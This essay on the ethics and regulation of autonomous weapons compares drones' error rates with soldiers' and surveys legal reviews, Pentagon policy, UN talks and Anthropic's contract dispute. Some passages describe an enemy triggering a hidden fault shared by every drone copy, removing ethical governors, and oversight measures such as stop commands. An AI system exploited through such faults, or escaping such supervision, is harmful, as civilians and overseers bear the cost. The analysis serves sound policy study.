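Sparrow is right about how we should judge the soldier, who chooses whether to kill the civilians and should kill none. But a commander has to choose whether to send soldiers or machines. If she knows from past wars that some of her soldiers will commit crimes, she can't expect perfection from either force. She can demand it of her soldiers and punish those who fall short, but her demand won't protect the civilians they kill.

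Perfection is also an unreasonable standard for honest mistakes. A careful soldier may shoot a farmer because smoke makes his rake look like a rifle, and the law of war does not treat every such mistake as a crime. Many of a drone's errors would resemble this mistake more than murder. Sparrow's standard gives the commander a reason to avoid a drone that she knows will attack prisoners, but human soldiers sometimes attack prisoners too.

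Some defenders of these weapons appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which caused more destruction. Sparrow replies that people who choose the lesser of two threats have not really consented to being attacked, and that they may have done nothing to bring the war about. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks their preference makes the attack right. But if an attack is coming anyway, their preference is still a good reason to choose the method they fear less.

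### A thousand soldiers and a thousand copies

Average error rates don't show an important difference between people and copies of a program. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, each by a different soldier with a 1% chance of attacking wrongly, and one soldier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. On average, 10 of the attacks will be wrongful.

The army could instead send 1,000 drones that all run the same software. There is a 0.5% chance that this campaign will involve some condition that triggers a hidden fault, such as an unfamiliar kind of light that makes civilian lorries look like tanks. If it does, every drone attacks wrongly. If it doesn't, none of them does. The average is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 wrongful attacks, half as many as with soldiers, but the possible outcomes are very different:

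| | Soldiers | Identical drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of no wrongful attacks | About 0.004% | 99.5% |
| Chance of more than 20 | Less than 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrongful | Practically zero | 0.5% |

The drones will almost certainly have a perfect record in their first campaign, and the army may conclude that they are safe. But if it fights 100 such campaigns, each with the same independent chance of the fault, there is a 39% chance of at least one disaster.

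Real soldiers' errors are not independent either. Soldiers in a unit share orders, officers and experiences, and Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Statisticians measure this kind of connection with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if they all happen together. If each of *n* attacks has a probability *p* of being wrongful, and every pair of attacks has the same correlation, the standard deviation of the number of wrongful attacks (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is:

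- √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

This figure is about 3 for the independent soldiers and about 71 for the identical drones. A correlation of only 0.05 between the soldiers would raise theirs to about 22, so even a slight tendency to go wrong together makes very bad campaigns much more likely. Soldiers and identical drones therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large.

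Someone who cares only about the average should still choose the drones. A civilian who thinks only of her own safety might too, since an attack near her home is half as likely to be wrongful. In that respect the drones could meet Simpson and Müller's condition that autonomous weapons make civilians safer. But 1,000 wrongful attacks in one campaign can do more damage than the same number spread over a century. They could wipe out whole villages, leaving nobody to look after the orphans, or draw another country into the war.

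The damage from such a failure depends partly on how quickly the drones attack. If they attack one after another over several weeks, and the army notices the fault and grounds them after 20 wrongful attacks, the average falls from 5 to 0.1. Engineers can then correct every copy, which is much easier than curing 1,000 soldiers of a prejudice. If all the drones attack within the same minute, nobody can stop them in time. An army that wants the benefits of identical software therefore has a good reason to send its drones in small groups and check the results, although this gives up some of the speed that makes them attractive. The army also has to assess those results more honestly than the Pentagon did in its first account of the Kabul strike.

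Using two different programs would offer only limited protection. If each program controls 500 drones and has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, an average of 5 drones would still fail. A disaster would usually be half as large but almost twice as likely. The two programs might also share a fault if they were trained on the same photographs.

### Enemies, orders and the number of wars

The 0.5% figure assumes that the fault appears by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can trigger it on purpose. If the enemy has more than a 1% chance of triggering it across the whole fleet, the average number of wrongful attacks will be above 10, and the drones will be worse than the soldiers. Enemies deceive soldiers too, for example by giving them false information about who lives in a house. But soldiers who have heard about a trick may become suspicious the next time, while drones with frozen software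 will keep making the same mistake until someone updates them.

Soldiers can also refuse to commit a crime. In 1968, American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between some of the troops and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. Many soldiers at My Lai did not refuse, and a drone with a well-designed ethical governor would refuse some unlawful orders more dependably than most soldiers do. But whoever controls the software can remove the governor from every drone at once. A dictator who wants to massacre a town may need only a few technicians if he has autonomous weapons, whereas with human troops he needs hundreds of people to obey, any of whom might refuse, warn the victims or talk to a journalist.

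Obedient machines could prevent many civilian deaths if most wrongful killings are by soldiers disobeying orders, as in a revenge attack. But when the orders themselves are criminal, using obedient machines removes one of the last obstacles to carrying them out, which is that soldiers might refuse. Arkin's comparison is therefore most convincing for an army whose leaders want to obey the law and have trouble controlling their troops.

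A drone can't fear prison as a soldier can, but it also has no urge for revenge for that fear to restrain. Armies also don't always carry out the threat of prison. Prosecutors charged eight Marines over Haditha, but the only conviction was for negligent dereliction of duty, and it brought no prison time. The threat is more useful against the people who buy and launch the drones, if courts can show that they were at fault.

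The comparison also assumes that the army would fight the same battles either way. Sparrow argues that robotic weapons make war more likely, because a government that uses them has fewer soldiers' deaths to justify to voters. In the example, the drones' average error rate is half the soldiers'. But if having drones led the government to order 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the average number of wrongful attacks would rise from 5 to 15, compared with 10 if soldiers made the original 1,000 attacks. Sparrow notes that this problem is not specific to autonomous weapons, since remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger. The problem may hardly matter for a country defending itself against an invasion.

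### Does killing by machine disrespect the enemy?

Sparrow's main objection in *Robots and respect* would apply even to a drone that never hit the wrong target. He takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that the rules of war rest on respect for the people we fight. On Nagel's view, whatever we do to someone intentionally must be a response to him as a person, not just to his situation. A soldier who shoots an enemy can meet this requirement by recognising that the man is fighting and that he would have a right not to be attacked if he were a civilian. Sparrow suggests that when an autonomous weapon selects the man, nobody has decided whether he should live or die.

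Sparrow then notes that his own argument has a weakness, because it treats the machine as the killer. If the machine is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launched it and the person it kills. She doesn't know whom it will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away doesn't usually know who is inside either, and a soldier who lays a landmine doesn't know who will step on it. If these weapons are compatible with respect, ignorance of the victim's identity can't be enough to rule out autonomous weapons. Sparrow adds that many people are uneasy about landmines too, so the comparison does not entirely favour autonomous weapons.

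Sparrow therefore relies on a more modest argument, that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no pain, and societies differ about which treatment of a body is contemptuous. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which he interprets as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. If so, using these weapons expresses disrespect whatever the officer privately feels, and states have good reason to ban them. He admits that this argument is much weaker than many critics of the weapons would like.

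*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. It also argues that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and sending autonomous weapons would cause fewer civilian casualties, sending the weapons is consistent with respect as we ordinarily understand it.

The first point is a strong objection to the claim that nobody decides who dies, for the reasons Sparrow gives. It is less decisive against the argument from convention, because a convention can separate two things that are otherwise alike. Spitting on a flag is an insult, while spitting on any other piece of cloth, such as a tablecloth, is only bad manners. But Sparrow needs better evidence that the convention exists. People who say in surveys that they oppose killer robots may just expect the robots to malfunction, and their opposition would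 then have nothing to do with respect for enemy soldiers.

The point about casualties concerns civilians, whereas Sparrow is mainly concerned with the enemy soldiers whom the weapon is meant to kill. Sparing civilians does not make the soldiers' deaths more respectful, but it may still be a good enough reason to use the weapon. If mutilating an enemy's corpse would somehow save ten civilians, many of us would think it permissible but still regard it as an insult to the dead man. Sparrow's argument from convention is probably also a real objection that saving enough lives can outweigh.

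### What remains if the machine only has to do better

The comparison with soldiers most weakens the argument that nobody can fully verify a weapon's ethical reasoning. Nobody can verify a soldier's reasoning either, and Turing's theorem does not determine whether a drone errs once in a hundred attacks or once in a million. If the drone only has to do better than soldiers, its makers need good evidence of its error rate instead of proof that it makes no errors.

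That evidence is hard to obtain. The makers would need a comparable figure for soldiers, which the Iraq survey does not provide. They would also have to look for faults that affect every copy, and tests in ordinary conditions may not reveal them. Doubts about verification therefore remain a reason for caution, even if they no longer rule the weapon out.

Disagreement about values still matters, because we can't count wrongful attacks without deciding which attacks are wrongful. Suppose soldiers and drones each carry out 100 attacks on similar targets. Ten of the soldiers' attacks kill 40 civilians each, 30 of the drones' attacks kill 20 each, and the rest kill none. If the acceptable limit is 30 civilian deaths per attack, ten of the soldiers' attacks were disproportionate and none of the drones' were. If the limit is 10, the soldiers' total is still ten, but the drones' is 30. People who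 disagree about the limit may therefore disagree about which force did better. The comparison is much easier for acts that almost everyone condemns, such as shooting prisoners, and Arkin's case is strongest there.

The argument about responsibility does not require machines to be perfect. Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* that typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause, and a lower error rate doesn't change this for the killings that still happen. The objections about respect and about killing for the right reasons also apply to a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

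Each of these objections can be outweighed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a machine could save enough lives to justify using it despite their objection, and the same seems true of the objection about responsibility. If drones would carry out 9 wrongful attacks where soldiers would carry out 10, it might be reasonable to send the soldiers so that somebody can answer for each death. If the drones would carry out 1 and the soldiers 100, the people in the town would have good reason to want the drones.

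## What do states and AI companies require in place of a guarantee?

No rule now in force requires proof that an autonomous weapon will never kill wrongly. Governments instead ask for legal reviews, realistic tests and some human judgement over the use of force, and some AI companies limit what armies may do with their models. These rules partly address the doubts about verification, but they leave most disputes about values to commanders. They also require that people remain responsible, without ensuring that anyone can fairly be blamed.

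### Legal reviews and changing software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Passing such a review is much easier than giving a guarantee. Soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully, so lawyers don't reject a rifle because someone could shoot a prisoner with it. They consider how the army intends to use the weapon, and they may set conditions. For example, they might allow a drone that hunts tanks to attack in open country but not in towns. The commander still has to judge whether each attack is proportionate, perhaps before she knows where the drone will find a tank.

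Software makes reviews harder because it can change after the lawyers have finished. Suppose the enemy starts hiding tanks under hay after the lawyers approve the drone, so engineers retrain its network. The drone now finds the hidden tanks but also mistakes some hay wagons for them. Article 36 covers new weapons, but it doesn't specify how large an update must be before the drone counts as new. Military lawyers generally want a fresh review if a change significantly affects what the weapon does. Nobody can tell whether it does by reading the network's weights, so the army has to repeat many of its tests to learn whether it needs another review. If a drone keeps learning during its mission, it attacks with software that has changed since the lawyers approved it.

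Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. A review can improve an army's own decisions, but civilians in the country under attack can't verify the result.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are more detailed. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to enable commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Arms Control Association notes that this policy did not change when the Department of Defense revised the directive that year.

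The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks for an hour within ten square kilometres has used her judgement about the target, the time and the place. If the area includes a village, it is unclear whether that judgement is enough. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition.

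The testing rules are stricter. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If engineers change the software, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work. Retesting addresses part of the problem that updates create for Article 36 reviews, but it can miss rare failures, as the original tests can.

The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive one or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. The need is most likely to seem urgent during a war, when an unreviewed weapon would go straight into combat. The reviews don't cover laboratory work or field experiments. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them, according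 to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive does less to address values and responsibility. It refers questions about acceptable civilian harm to the law of war and the rules of engagement, so it doesn't settle how many civilian deaths destroying a tank can justify. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) describes a duty on operators to act with appropriate care. That duty would help hold a careless captain accountable for bombing a bus, but it wouldn't help find someone to blame if everyone had been careful. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about these weapons.

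### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security argued that the directive's definitions needed updating but not an overhaul. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year from now on. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle.

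The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This falls short of a guarantee because it covers only conditions that somebody has specified. Robustness extends to unexpected conditions, but requires the system only to maintain "a level of performance" in them. A weapon could meet both definitions perfectly while following a very permissive limit on civilian deaths, because they concern whether it does what its users require.

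The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't specify who is accountable for a wrongful killing.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed update would weaken existing safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians. The host country might then restrict American forces' use of its bases. An enemy who knew this would have reason to look for such failures even if the deaths brought no military advantage.

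The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June that would turn much of the directive into law. According to Liang, it would require the following of autonomous weapons:

- Operators can supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it.
- The weapon has a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- It keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

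The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It sets no acceptable error rate for that decision, since even one mistake could be catastrophic. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that other weapons worked as expected, but the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Liang considered the draft's passage through Congress uncertain, and the version from the equivalent House committee left more to the Pentagon.

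These reviews may soon have to cover many more weapons. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Senior officials can examine a few large programmes closely, but they would find it much harder to examine dozens of cheap drones whose makers changed the software every month.

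### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, wants limits that leave less to commanders. In 2021 it recommended that states:

- prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people;
- restrict all others by limiting their targets, the area, duration and scale of their use, and the situations in which armies may use them, and by requiring human supervision with time to intervene.

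The ICRC gives objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, as an example of permitted targets, and places without civilians as an example of permitted situations. Under both limits, a drone could attack a tank in an empty desert but not one beside a block of flats.

This answers the argument about verification better than a general demand for testing, because engineers would have fewer situations to test. It also avoids many disputes about values, since nobody has to decide how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a tank if the drone may not attack near civilians.

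The ban on targeting people has a practical reason behind it as well as a moral one. A tank usually remains a lawful target, whereas a soldier can become protected in a second by raising his hands. The ban doesn't fully solve this problem, because a tank's crew can surrender too. The ban also rules out sending drones to clear a trench, even if they would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers would. That is hard to justify for anyone who accepts Arkin's comparison with soldiers, unless being selected by a machine is itself a wrong.

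The proposal does less to establish responsibility. It gives supervisors a clearer duty, and a commander who used a banned weapon would obviously be at fault. But a permitted drone might still bomb a surrendering crew even though everyone had followed the rules.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on elements for a possible international instrument. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described them to delegates the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

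The elements include a non-binding working description of these weapons. They require human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances. This requirement addresses the same worry as the verification argument, but understanding a weapon's likely effects is much easier than proving what it will do.

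The draft that states discussed in March also recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to a machine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). This would stop a government from blaming its software, but it wouldn't identify a person who deserved the blame.

Despite the agreement, states also disagree about how much control people need. Forty-two states supported "meaningful human control" in 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as The Cove reports. A government can more easily call a loose arrangement "appropriate" than "meaningful", but neither word makes clear whether a commander may leave a drone to hunt targets for an hour. Russia told the delegates that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded late changes and that the final text had lost important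 paragraphs.

Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules. According to Jurist, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

Russia argued that existing law was enough. It had also told delegates in September that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, an argument similar to Arkin's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States wanted voluntary guidelines and proposed five more years of talks about them. Two European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and voluntary parts.

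The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but also compared it to a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Until states adopt an instrument, only existing law binds armies, and it doesn't specifically prohibit autonomous weapons.

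### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can set their own limits if governments will buy on those terms. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability. Better evidence of reliability could therefore remove Anthropic's objection to these weapons, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks machines can never kill for the right reasons.

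The Pentagon held that the law should determine how the armed forces use the tools they buy, and that a private supplier should not have a veto. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

Trump's June memorandum made the government's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change one without approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets it as ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

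The government has a good argument that the decision should be its own, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and troops could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle. But Anthropic's warning about reliability was partly like a manufacturer's warning not to fire a missile in extreme cold, which doesn't give the manufacturer control of foreign policy. "Any lawful use" doesn't address that warning, because a use can be lawful even if the model isn't good enough for it.

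Other leading companies have set weaker limits. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Under a February 2026 agreement with OpenAI, the Pentagon may not use the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this limit may exclude much less than Anthropic's. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them off the drones.

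A company's refusal may only delay a weapon. The memorandum tells agencies to buy from several suppliers and to adapt open-source models, which developers can't easily control once they are downloaded. Company policies also barely address the other two arguments. Anthropic's limit doesn't determine how much civilian harm is acceptable, and none of these policies identifies who must answer to a victim's family.

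### Proofs, logs and custodians

In 2014, Englert and colleagues called for machine-checked proofs, signed logs and registered custodians, but stressed that they would prefer nobody to develop autonomous weapons at all. Under their proposals, only governments could own these weapons. Each weapon would carry a visible sign, as combatants must, and an identifier listing its nation, manufacturer and model. The producer would need approval from a national or international authority before the weapon could be used.

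The weapon would sign its log with a secret key kept in protected hardware. The authority would hold the matching public key, which anyone could use to check the signatures. Engineers could also include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, to reveal missing entries as well as altered ones.

The signature wouldn't show that an entry was true. If the drone mistook a bus for a lorry, the log would preserve the word "lorry" unaltered, so investigators would also need the original video.

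Current rules contain only partial versions of these safeguards:

| Proposal by Englert and colleagues | Closest current or proposed rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Directive 3000.09 requires verification and testing | A duty to supply a formal proof |
| Signed log | The Senate draft would require records of target selection | Protection against later changes |
| Registered custodian | Directive 3000.09 gives operators a duty of care | A public authority's record of who is responsible for each weapon |
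| Type approval | Article 36 and the directive require reviews | An approving authority outside the armed forces |

A victim's family could go to the custodian for an explanation, and perhaps for compensation. But if a national authority registered her, that authority would belong to the government whose army used the weapon, so it might be reluctant to investigate.

Of the proposals, the proof has become more realistic since 2014, because AI has made formal verification much less work. Several existing and proposed rules are precise enough to verify in part, though no one could write an exact specification for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Engineers might prove that a drone's software never orders an attack outside a set area or after a set time, and that it always responds to a command to stop. To keep to these limits in practice, the drone would still need accurate navigation,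 a working clock and an unjammed radio link.
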